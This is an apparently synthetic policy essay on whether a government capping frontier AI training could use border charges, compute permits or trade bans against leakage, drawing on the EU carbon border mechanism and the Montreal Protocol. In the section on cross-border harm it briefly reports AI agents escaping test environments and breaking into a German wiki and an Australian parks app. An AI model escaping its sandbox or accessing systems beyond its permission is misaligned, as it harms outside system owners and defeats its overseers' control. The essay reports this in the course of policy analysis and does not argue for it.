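# Border adjustments and market-access conditions as a response to leakage of AI development

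## Unilateral AI rules and the problem of leakage

Border measures are charges or conditions that a government applies to foreign products and services entering its market. One use is to keep a strict domestic rule from pushing the regulated activity into countries without such a rule, a problem economists call leakage. The standard example comes from climate policy. If one country taxes the carbon emissions of its steelworks and its neighbour does not, some steelmaking may move next door, along with its emissions. A government that restricts the development of powerful AI could face the same problem and might respond with border measures.

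In September 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems in several incidents, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, called for a slower pace of AI development. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how laboratories could do this by running their most advanced research below full speed, for example under a cap on the computing power it uses, while selling AI as before. If Congress wrote such a cap into law and no other country followed, American laboratories would train their next models later or make them smaller, while laboratories in China, Europe or the Gulf could carry on. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that September that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge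 to China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Such a law has a jurisdictional gap. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI in use, a domestic regulator has direct authority only over companies and users inside its territory. The rules apply to foreign providers only when they sell or operate there.

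### Frontier models and harm that crosses borders

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers improve them. Lawmakers may want a firmer definition, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy proposal, ties the term to capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. A regulator must then judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before knowing whether the rule covers it. Some contributors to the proposal would have preferred a definition based on whether the developer aims to produce new and broad capabilities.

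Developers supply these models in hosted or open-weight form. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API). The provider can monitor these requests and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall it afterwards.

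Either kind can do damage in a country where its developer has no customers. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyberattacks, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker with a foreign model can reach a target in any country. AI can also do harm without a user. Parrack recounts that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, took over a German software wiki and got into a parks app run by the Australian state of New South Wales. The American company was testing these agents, so a German ban on selling them would not have protected the wiki's owners. Keeping foreign products out of one market reduces harm of this sort only if it changes what their developers build and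 how they test it.

### Leakage and the leakage rate

Leakage is the part of an activity cut back under one country's rules that reappears in countries without those rules. The leakage rate gives its size:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the rule ÷ reduction at home

In *Climate Change Policy in the International Context*, Weisbach and Kortum illustrate leakage with a carbon tax that lowers American emissions by 100 units and raises foreign emissions by 20. The leakage rate is 20%, and global emissions fall by 80 units.

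For AI, the activity might be frontier training, measured in compute. In an invented example, laboratories in the home country would have used 1,000 units next year, but a cap limits them to 600, a reduction of 400. Foreign laboratories used 200 units this year and would have used 260 next year without the cap, but with it they use 320. The leakage rate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%, and the cap reduces world training by 340 units. Counting the whole foreign increase, from 200 to 320, would give a rate of 30% because it would include growth that the cap didn't cause. The figure of 260 is difficult to establish because it can't be observed once the cap is in place.

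A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but a unit of AI training may be far more dangerous in a careless laboratory than in a careful one. If each foreign unit in the invented example were seven times as dangerous as a domestic one, the 60 extra units would count as 420 against the 400 saved, and the cap would leave the world worse off at a leakage rate of only 15%. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, notes that, in general, a rate above 100% makes a protective rule harmful. Climate economists recognise a version of the weighting problem when production moves to countries with dirtier power. The weight could also be less than one, because a foreign laboratory that reproduces what others already sell adds less new danger than a laboratory that builds more advanced systems than anyone else.

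Leakage is also different from catching up. If Chinese developers trail by six months and American developers pause for three, the gap halves even though nothing has changed in China, so the leakage rate is zero. Johnson's objection is mostly about the lead, which a unilateral cap would shorten even without leakage. A border measure could protect the lead only to the extent that it slowed foreign developers, for instance by denying them revenue.

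### How restricted work could move abroad

Leakage occurs most directly when companies relocate. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 that a regime could be counterproductive if it gave companies a reason to move to places with lighter rules. Computation moves more easily than steelmaking, since engineers can run a training job in a data centre on another continent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about data-centre taxes, which may lead mobile firms to shift where they train and run their models unless several jurisdictions adopt the taxes together. It considers taxing consumption instead because customers are less mobile. Market-access conditions rest on the same reasoning, since a company can leave a country and still want to sell there.

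How much a developer wants to sell in a country depends on the size of the market there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, raises the possibility that companies would leave the United Kingdom rather than meet requirements they did not already comply with, and considers the much larger European Union better placed to set rules that others adopt. But a company can stop selling in Britain without moving any research out of the country. American developers could drop the British market and still train the same models.

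Leakage can also happen without any company relocating. If domestic laboratories delay their next models, customers at home and in third countries may turn to foreign ones, and the revenue helps pay for the next round of foreign training. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers who already build products on Chinese open-weight models. Hardware constrains hosted services, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to provide AI services to international markets. Open-weight models avoid this limit because customers supply their own computers, but developers earn much less from the use of models they give away.

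The remaining route for leakage is through inputs. A carbon tax reduces demand for fuel at home, which lowers the world price, so users elsewhere burn more. Weisbach and Kortum regard this as the core of the leakage problem and note that border adjustments do nothing about it, which helps explain why such adjustments remove only about a third of leakage in the studies they review. In AI, the corresponding inputs would be chips and researchers. If American laboratories bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have more to sell to everyone else, and researchers with less to do might take jobs abroad.

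Two things limit leakage through spare chips. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so the spare chips would go mainly to other buyers. And under the kind of pacing Parrack describes, laboratories would keep most of the chips and use them to serve customers. A cap on all large data centres would release many more chips than a cap on research. Either way, conditions on foreign AI services entering the home market do not affect the flow of chips, which only controls on the chips themselves can limit.

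### Followers who slow down with the leader

Leakage can be negative, meaning that one country's rule also reduces the harm in other countries. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, describe how carbon pricing leads firms to invent cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries without a carbon price and lowers emissions there. The effect may be stronger in AI because followers learn directly from the leader's products, mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

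In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the question should be what the gap would look like if American laboratories slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. An American slowdown would shrink some of the second part but would not affect the first.

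How much an American slowdown would slow a follower could depend heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from American sources. If, hypothetically, that share were half and American progress fell by half, the follower would lose a quarter of its own progress, provided the borrowed part shrank proportionally. The loss might be delayed, because a follower six months behind still has six months of published work and released models to learn from. Theft could also offset it. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets, and counts the time to improve security among the benefits of a slower pace.

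Recent events fit the idea that followers depend on the leader but fall well short of proving it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that, by late November 2026, Chinese models risked falling up to nine months behind their competitors under the combined pressure of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In an Anthropic post describing two scenarios for 2028, the outcome likewise depends on whether American policymakers cut off access to chips and to distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it describes and has an interest in the policies it recommends. Hsiao's evidence that borrowing goes both ways also complicates the idea of one-way dependence, since Americans who build on Chinese open-weight models would lose something too if Chinese development slowed.

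Other developers might also slow down by choice. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if competitors do not follow. A government could write the same condition into a national cap. That would limit leakage, because the restriction would end before much work had moved. But the government would also give up the restriction just when other countries had declined to join it.

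### The instruments and the argument for them

A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to the cost that a domestic rule imposes on domestic producers. The leading example is the EU's carbon border mechanism. An importer who pays the charge may bring the product in. A non-party trade ban is harsher because members of a treaty refuse to trade listed goods with countries outside it, as under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A government can escape the ban by joining the treaty or meeting its terms.

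A market-access condition lets a product or service into the home market only if it, its maker or its country meets a standard. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a milder example from EU financial regulation, which makes entry easier for firms whose home countries can show that their rules are equivalent.

Export controls restrict what leaves the home country, such as advanced chips, and so limit what foreign developers can build, whereas the three border measures limit what those developers can sell. A country can also use trade pressure as a bargaining tool without tying it to a particular product. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade in order to reach a mutual slowdown.

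The case for using border measures against AI leakage rests on four premises:

1. Leakage is substantial: without a border measure, a good part of the restricted work would reappear abroad.

2. Foreign developers value the home market more than it would cost them to comply.

3. The home government can deny access in practice, to services that arrive over the internet as well as to goods.

4. The measure can survive trade law and the retaliation of other governments.

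The first premise gives the reason to act, and the other three concern whether the action would work. A government might still want a market-access condition if leakage turned out to be small, because the condition also protects domestic users from unsafe foreign products. It would then have to justify the restriction on trade on product safety grounds, rather than as a response to work moving abroad.

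### How large is leakage?

Carbon is the only field with many estimates of leakage, and those estimates depend on the method. Most economists have used models of the whole economy to compute how production and trade adjust when some countries impose a carbon price. Weisbach and Kortum count more than fifty such peer-reviewed studies since 2000. In most of them, leakage is between 5% and 30% when rich countries adopt a carbon price large enough to cut world emissions by about a tenth. Chen and colleagues found average leakage of 27% across 25 modelling studies of emissions trading, in which governments cap emissions and companies trade permits. The results ranged from −8% to 90%.

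Studies of what companies actually did give lower estimates of leakage through trade. Chen and colleagues pooled the observational studies and found no statistically significant effect of emissions trading on international trade. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and puts the median leakage rate at about 3% and the average at 14%. The average is higher because leakage was slight in most places and heavy in a few, chiefly small open economies and sectors such as basic metals. For cement and steel plants, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, also from the OECD, estimates that trade offset roughly 13% of domestic emissions cuts. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found that the share of carbon-regulated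 products French firms bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points after the EU scheme began.

The effect on investment is clearer. In the four studies that Chen and colleagues could combine, emissions trading was associated with a significant shift of investment away from the regulated area, and research on French and German firms found the shift strongest in industries that can move easily. Companies seem to keep existing plants running but build new ones elsewhere.

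These low rates were observed under mild rules. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, attribute the scarcity of evidence for leakage largely to the modest ambition of past climate policy, because for years European permits were cheap and vulnerable industries got many of them free. Pirlot agrees, and adds that missing evidence does not make leakage a myth. A binding cap on frontier training would be much stricter than an early carbon price, so it may well cause more leakage than the observed carbon rates suggest.

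There appears to be no estimate of a leakage rate for AI, modelled or observed, and there has been no natural experiment to measure one. The reference cases in *Beyond Training* are the EU's AI Act, a revoked American executive order, a British code of practice and a Californian statute, none of which caps training. The available evidence is indirect, and the most solid part of it concerns compute. In RAND's 2025 figures, the United States had 77% of the combined capacity counted and China had 12%. Parrack puts the current American advantage at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier put it at ten to one and concluded that safety rules would not cause the United States to lose its lead.

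Those shares set a rough ceiling on how much work could move to China in the short run. Suppose an American cap removed training equal to ten percentage points in RAND's figures. To replace all of it, China would have to nearly double its compute despite export controls. If China diverted a fifth of its existing compute, the leakage rate would be 24%, and other Chinese uses would lose that compute. Climate models also suggest leakage would be limited. Chen and colleagues found that leakage falls by 4.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of world emissions a scheme covers, and an American cap would cover most of the world's frontier compute from the start.

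The ceiling limits the amount of training, but danger may not rise with that amount. RAND observes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with much less compute can therefore still train a frontier model, and one may be enough to pose a danger.

Evidence from performance scores is harder to interpret. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, while the United States had no cap on training. If a cap had been in force, an observer could easily have mistaken this ordinary progress by followers for leakage. Abiri uses the figure to make a different argument, that dropping safety rules for speed gives an advantage that lasts only months.

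The evidence on relocation consists mainly of threats. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if its regulations proved too onerous. The EU passed its AI Act the following year, and OpenAI still sells there. Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows toward regulated markets, but much of the research on regulation and innovation behind this claim concerns environmental rules. One company's decision to stay under rules that do not limit training is weak evidence of what companies would do under a cap.

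The first premise therefore looks weak for the United States over the first year or two of a cap. Most of the relevant compute is American, the largest rival is short of chips, and part of that rival's progress comes from American models. The premise becomes more plausible the longer the cap lasts, since the carbon evidence suggests that new investment moves first, and a data centre planned for Texas could be built in another country instead. For a small jurisdiction such as Britain, the premise is plausible from the start because companies can leave easily, but such a jurisdiction also has little to bargain with at its border.

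## The EU's carbon border charge and whether AI could have one

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers release in making certain goods. European producers already face a carbon price under the emissions trading system that the EU launched in 2005, which requires a steelworks or cement plant to hold one allowance for every tonne it emits. The number of allowances falls each year, and the border charge applies their market price to imports. An AI version would also need a domestic price, a quantity to apply it to, and a way to determine that quantity for a model trained abroad.

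### How the EU works out the charge

The charge covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Importers began reporting in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods that have entered the EU since 1 January 2026. It depends on embedded emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released in making the goods and the materials that went into them. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, note that these include emissions from generating the electricity used to make cement and fertilisers, but not steel and aluminium.

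An importer may use the foreign plant's own emissions figures if an independent verifier has checked them. Otherwise, the importer must use default values that the Commission sets for each product and country. According to *CBAM certificates and price*, on Luxembourg's environment portal, the Commission adds a mark-up to these values to encourage importers to use real figures. A cleaner-than-average plant therefore benefits from having its emissions verified.

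The importer then buys one certificate for each tonne of emissions. The European Commission sets the certificate price at the average auction price of allowances (*Price of CBAM certificates*), quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. The price was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 in the second. It rose to €82.32 in the third, the latest available, as Crane (2026) reported for Turkish exporters in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*.

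European producers in these industries still get some allowances free, an older protection against leakage. The EU allots them according to past output and the emissions of an efficient plant. If importers paid for every tonne, they would pay more than European producers do, so the EU subtracts a similar amount from their bill, calculated as a benchmark for the product multiplied by a factor that shrinks as free allowances are phased out. Under current law, the free allowances end by the mid-2030s. In July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying the end until 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026), but this is not yet law.

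Importers can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the rules the Commission issued in November 2026, which recognise pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. Only the price actually paid counts, after subtracting free allowances, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm it. Companies importing no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt from the whole procedure.

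EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the formula, which amounts to this:

charge = (embedded emissions − benchmark × factor) × certificate price − carbon price paid abroad

Suppose a European company imported 1,000 tonnes of steel in August 2026 from a foreign blast-furnace mill, and a verifier confirmed 2.2 tonnes of embedded emissions per tonne of steel. Take a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes and a factor of 97.5%, both chosen for illustration. The deduction is 1.365 tonnes, leaving 0.835 to pay for. The company needs 835 certificates, which at €82.32 cost about €68,700, or €69 per tonne of steel. The bill changes a good deal with the circumstances:

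| Circumstances | Certificates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verified emissions, no carbon price abroad | 835 | €68,700 |
| The mill paid €10 for each tonne it emitted | 568 | €46,700 |
| No verified data, default value of 2.6 tonnes | 1,235 | €101,700 |
| Verified emissions, free allowances fully gone | 2,200 | €181,100 |

The company cannot pay yet, because certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). It must hand them in by 30 September 2027. The legal publisher Mondaq puts the penalty for falling short at €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation.

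### Simulated effects on leakage

Nobody has paid the charge yet, so trade figures for 2026 can show at most how companies behaved in anticipation of it. The main estimates of its effect come from simulations, in which economists fit a model of production and trade to data and compare the model's results with and without a border charge.

Clausing and colleagues used plant-level data covering nearly all the world's aluminium and steel production. In their model, a carbon price in the EU and the UK raises world metal prices, so plants elsewhere produce and emit more. The border charge removes roughly one third of that increase. Some of the increase remains because foreign producers sell less to Europe and more to everyone else. The model assumes full implementation, with no free allowances and emissions from electricity included for both metals, so the actual charge is considerably weaker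 in its first years.

A border charge's effect on leakage depends heavily on which emissions it covers. Park, Rausch and Karplus (2026), in *Environmental Ambition and Economic Protectionism*, modelled about 300 steel mills in 48 countries to estimate leakage if the EU cut its own steel emissions by 30%. Leakage was 16% when the charge covered all embedded emissions, but 36% when it covered only emissions above a benchmark. The EU also subtracts a benchmark while free allowances last, so the 36% figure may be the better guide to the charge's early years.

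Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the present mechanism in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*. They modelled 131 manufacturing sectors and, in the model, raised the EU carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne. The "leakage tariff" in the table is their alternative, explained below.

| Border measure | Fall in world emissions | Effect on EU welfare |
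|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85% | loss of $25 billion |
| Present charge, few sectors | 0.87% | similar loss |
| Charge on all sectors, true emissions known | 1.43% | gain |
| Leakage tariff on imports | 0.97% | loss almost halved |
| Leakage tariff plus export subsidies | 1.28% | loss of $4 billion |

The studies are compatible because they measure different things. A charge on steel and aluminium can remove a third of the foreign increase in those two metals but have almost no effect on total leakage if most of it happens in sectors the charge does not cover. A charge on AI would have the same weakness if it covered chatbots but not the other products through which a foreign developer earns money.

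### Carbon prices in other countries

A border charge may also give foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. In the example above, the exporting country's government collected €10 a tonne, or €22,000, from the mill, and the importer owed the EU €22,000 less. The exporter's total cost stayed the same, but that money went to its own government instead of to the EU. Clausing and colleagues find that a border charge reduces the gains that countries without carbon prices make when Europe limits its own emissions.

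Some governments have acted consistently with this. China has extended its emissions trading to industries the charge covers, and Clausing and colleagues report that other countries have cited the EU's mechanism as a reason to consider or adopt carbon pricing. An earlier study by some of the same economists found that carbon pricing expanded around the world as discussion of the mechanism grew. That is a correlation, and some of those countries may have planned a carbon price anyway. The UK is preparing its own border charge for 2027, although its provisional rates imply a significantly lower cost than the EU's (Silva, 2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*).

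Producers can also pay little of a foreign carbon price. Under the November rules, only what a Chinese steelmaker spends on allowances can count toward a deduction, not the allowances it receives free, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). The rules also exclude prices that apply only to exports. Otherwise, a government could tax the small part of its steel that goes to Europe, keep the money, and leave the rest of its industry untaxed.

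### Exports, downstream goods and the cleanest steel

The mechanism has three known gaps, and each of them has a counterpart in AI.

The EU's carbon border charge applies to goods entering Europe, so it gives European exporters no relief. A German steelmaker selling in Egypt pays the European carbon price, while its competitors from elsewhere may pay none. In a simulation by Campolmi and colleagues, a higher carbon price with no border measure reduces EU exports by 9.4% in the average sector, and most leakage comes from these lost export sales.

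The EU's carbon border charge covers steel but not most products made from it, so a company can avoid the charge by importing finished parts instead of the metal. On 1 December 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists the tests for inclusion: carbon must account for at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes. The value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Both institutions must still formally adopt the agreement.

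Finally, exporters can send their cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, a practice known as resource shuffling. Suppose a company has a blast furnace that emits 2.2 tonnes per tonne of steel and a scrap-fed electric furnace that emits 0.3. If it used to supply Europe from the blast furnace and Asia from the electric one, it can swap the two. Its charge falls by more than four fifths once free allowances are gone, but world emissions stay the same. Silva (2026) reports in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* that the December agreement strengthens the Commission's powers against harmful shuffling, but notes that the full text was still unpublished.

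### A tariff that needs no data from abroad

Verifying emissions in thousands of foreign plants is expensive, and covering every sector would require a large bureaucracy. Campolmi and colleagues propose a Leakage Border Adjustment Mechanism, a tariff that avoids the need to measure how much carbon an import contains. When Europe raises its carbon price, European producers' costs and prices rise and buyers turn to imports, which increase by 11% in the average sector of the model. The EU would set the tariff just high enough to return imports to the level they would have had without the higher carbon price.

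Economists can calculate it for each sector from four things:

- the share of European spending that goes to European goods
- how strongly European buyers respond to import prices
- how strongly foreign suppliers respond to the price they receive
- how much output depends on energy

None of these requires visiting a foreign factory. The tariffs average only 1.3%, and every country faces the same rate on a given product, which should make them easier for trading partners to accept. With matching export subsidies averaging 3.7%, the scheme achieves about three quarters of the extra emissions cut that a perfect charge on every sector would.

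But a uniform tariff gives a foreign producer no reason to become cleaner. Clausing and colleagues point out that Mozambique's aluminium, made largely with hydropower, becomes more competitive in Europe under the present charge. The leakage tariff would tax it at the same rate as aluminium made with coal. This matters more for AI than for carbon. Campolmi and colleagues show large gains from stopping carbon leakage alone, but with AI the home government would also want foreign laboratories to become more careful.

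### What would be embedded in an AI service

Regulators can estimate a steelworks' emissions fairly well from the process it uses and the fuel it burns, and outsiders can check the estimates. Clausing and colleagues used steel data from Climate TRACE, which draws on satellite observations. A border charge on AI could apply to the compute used to train a model, or to the money a developer saved by not following the home country's safety rules.

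Training compute is the closer match to carbon. It has a unit, the arithmetic operation, and it is what a cap on frontier training would limit. But deciding which operations to count is difficult. Developers use much of their compute for experiments, abandoned runs and generating data, so a rule that counted only the final training run would miss that compute and encourage developers to move operations out of the final run. The EU faced a smaller version of this problem with steel, and it counts emissions from making the materials that go into a product.

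Distillation makes this harder because a small model can gain much of a large one's ability with little compute of its own. By analogy with steel, the regulator would add some of the large model's compute to the small one's total. If the large model were American and its developer had already paid a charge on that compute, the rule against charging twice would exempt the Chinese developer that copied it. A government trying to discourage distillation would probably not want that exemption.

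Foreign laboratories would also have to disclose the figure. Satellite images can locate a data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. The regulator could adapt the EU's default values by assuming a high figure for every foreign model and lowering it for any developer that let an auditor examine its records. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information. In late 2026, makers of cars and farm machinery in Europe warned that relying on default values could overstate real emissions. The overstatement could be much greater in AI, because developers sometimes use very different amounts of compute to build models of similar ability.

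Charging for avoided safety spending would serve the rule's purpose more directly. If testing and safeguards cost a domestic developer $100 million per model and a foreign developer spent $30 million, the charge would be $70 million. The regulator would have to audit the foreign developer's accounts, and it would be treating spending as a measure of safety. A laboratory that ran good tests cheaply would owe more than one that spent heavily on poor tests. The regulator could instead give credit for test results, but then it would be checking whether the model met the standard and would have little reason to convert the result into a charge.

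### Compute permits as a domestic price

A border adjustment must equal a cost that domestic producers bear, and a cap on each laboratory's compute does not produce a single figure for that cost. One laboratory might be willing to pay $5 million for another unit of compute while a competitor would pay only $1 million. Tradable permits would solve this. A government would cap total training compute for the year, sell or give out permits for that amount, and let laboratories trade them. The market price of a permit would then equal the marginal cost of the restriction, as the allowance price does for carbon. Compute permits and cap-and-trade for AI exist only as proposals, but they come closest to providing a domestic price that a border charge could use.

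A permit scheme does not by itself deal with the border. The EU ran its carbon market for 18 years before importers had to report anything, and relied on free allowances in the meantime. Whether an AI scheme needed a separate border charge would depend on who had to hold the permits:

- If the operator of a data centre in the home country needed them, a laboratory could avoid the scheme by training abroad.
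- If every company based in the home country needed them wherever it trained, moving the computation would no longer help, but foreign companies would remain outside.
- If anyone selling a model in the home market needed them, the scheme would cover foreign developers from the start, and the border charge would be part of the permit system.

The last design is the most promising against leakage, but it brings back the problem of exports. A foreign laboratory that sold only in other countries would need no permits, and a domestic one competing with it there would have a reason to develop a separate model for export. The design also requires a rule for dividing the charge among countries. Suppose permits cost $2 million per unit and a foreign developer used 80 units to train a model, making the full charge $160 million. If the United States, the EU and Japan each demanded the full amount, the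 developer would pay three times for the same training. If each charged only in proportion to its share of the model's sales, a country with a quarter of them would collect $40 million, and that amount would fall as the developer found more customers elsewhere.

Resource shuffling, in which a company sends its compliant products to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere, would be easier with AI than with steel. A steel company must own a clean plant to do it, but an AI developer could train a modest model for the regulated market and keep its most advanced one for other customers or its own research. The developer would look compliant while the dangerous work continued abroad. A regulator could prevent this by charging for all of the developer's training, but that would mean taxing a foreign company for work that never entered the country, which goes well beyond what the EU does with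 carbon.

A tax on the use of AI, of the kind considered in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, would need no border adjustment, because it would apply the same rate to foreign and domestic services when customers bought them. But it would not specifically discourage dangerous training, because it would tax careful and careless developers equally.

### When the rule is a standard

Most AI safety rules are standards. They require a developer to run certain tests, secure its model weights or report incidents, and no market sets a price for complying. A government that wanted to charge importers would therefore need its own method for calculating the charge.

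Price-based border charges do not need a domestic price. Park and colleagues describe an American bill, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act of 2025, that would charge imports for the pollution their production causes above a baseline, although the United States has no national carbon price. An AI regulator could similarly publish the estimated cost of complying with its standards and charge foreign developers that amount. Or it could follow Campolmi and colleagues and estimate how far the standards had shifted sales toward foreign services, without examining the foreign developers.

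Neither method is very convincing. In the model by Park and colleagues, a charge of the American type, without a domestic carbon price behind it, transmits only about an eighth of the price signal to foreign producers and mainly benefits domestic industry. Estimating lost sales is harder still. The tariffs of Campolmi and colleagues depend on estimates of how buyers respond to prices in established industries with good trade data, while AI developers change their products and prices every few months. A domestic developer lobbying for protection would have a strong incentive to blame its losses on the safety rules, and the regulator would have little evidence to dispute this.

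### Costs that do not grow with sales

Each tonne of steel adds emissions, so a carbon price raises the cost of every tonne, and a border charge on each imported tonne offsets the difference. By contrast, much of the cost of AI safety arises once per model. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, for example, costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million.

A charge for each use would therefore be far too high or too low for most companies. Suppose the rules cost $100 million per model and the leading domestic developer handles 10 billion requests, so compliance costs it one cent per request. At a charge of one cent, a foreign developer that avoided the $100 million and served 100 million requests in the home market would pay $1 million. One that served 20 billion would pay $200 million, twice what it had saved. The charge would also raise the price of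 every foreign request, whereas a fixed cost gives domestic developers little reason to raise their prices.

The best solution is a fee per model, paid before the developer enters the market. It would match how the cost arises and would influence the developer's decision whether to build and sell the model without the safeguards. Some costs grow with use, such as the computing power for filters that screen requests, and a small charge per request could cover those. A cap on training compute creates a different disadvantage, because it makes domestic models arrive later or perform worse. A permit price would capture part of this, but a fee paid by a competitor would not bring back the customers a company loses because its model is six months late.

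A flat fee would push small sellers out of the market. If the fee were $100 million, a foreign developer expecting $2 billion in sales there would pay it, and one expecting $50 million would leave. The EU exempts small importers through its 50-tonne threshold, which works because making a small shipment of steel emits little carbon. But a model with few customers can be as dangerous as a popular one, so exempting small sellers would leave out some of the models the rule is meant to control.

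### Paying to do something dangerous

The most serious objection is that an importer who pays a carbon charge may bring in steel no matter how much carbon was emitted to make it. This is acceptable for carbon because each tonne emitted does about the same small amount of harm, so the EU can leave the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply. If a single AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, a payment from its developer would not reduce the danger.

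The EU's system has a hard limit inside Europe, where the number of allowances is fixed. At the border, however, the Commission sets the price of certificates and sells as many as importers need. An AI charge copied from the border system would cap domestic training while allowing any amount of foreign training, as long as the charge was paid.

A government could close this gap by making foreign developers buy compute permits from the same capped supply as domestic ones. Each foreign model sold in the home market would leave less compute for everybody else, and the total compute used to train all the models on sale there could not exceed the cap. This is probably the strongest version of an AI border charge. It would still leave laboratories free to train models for other markets, and a wealthy foreign developer could outbid domestic laboratories for the permits. Home politicians would find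 that hard to defend if the developer were Chinese. A cap on total compute also does not stop one laboratory from using its share recklessly.

A charge works better alongside a minimum standard. The government would refuse models that failed its safety tests, to keep dangerous models out, and charge the others for any remaining cost advantage so that they don't undercut domestic developers. Raising the charge until almost nobody pays would be simpler, but it would amount to an unreliable ban, because a state-backed laboratory might pay anyway.

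## The Montreal Protocol's trade bans and whether an AI treaty could copy them

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Importers cannot pay to be exempt from the ban, whereas they can bring high-carbon goods into the EU by paying its carbon charge. A similar ban for AI would therefore not let anyone buy permission to do something dangerous.

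The best-known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs last long enough to reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The treaty took effect in 1989 and at first required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs, with a few exemptions, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

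### Article 4 and its three bans

In the current text published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), *Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports from non-parties of the main CFCs and of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, as of 1 January 1990. Members also had to ban exports of these substances to non-parties as of 1 January 1993.

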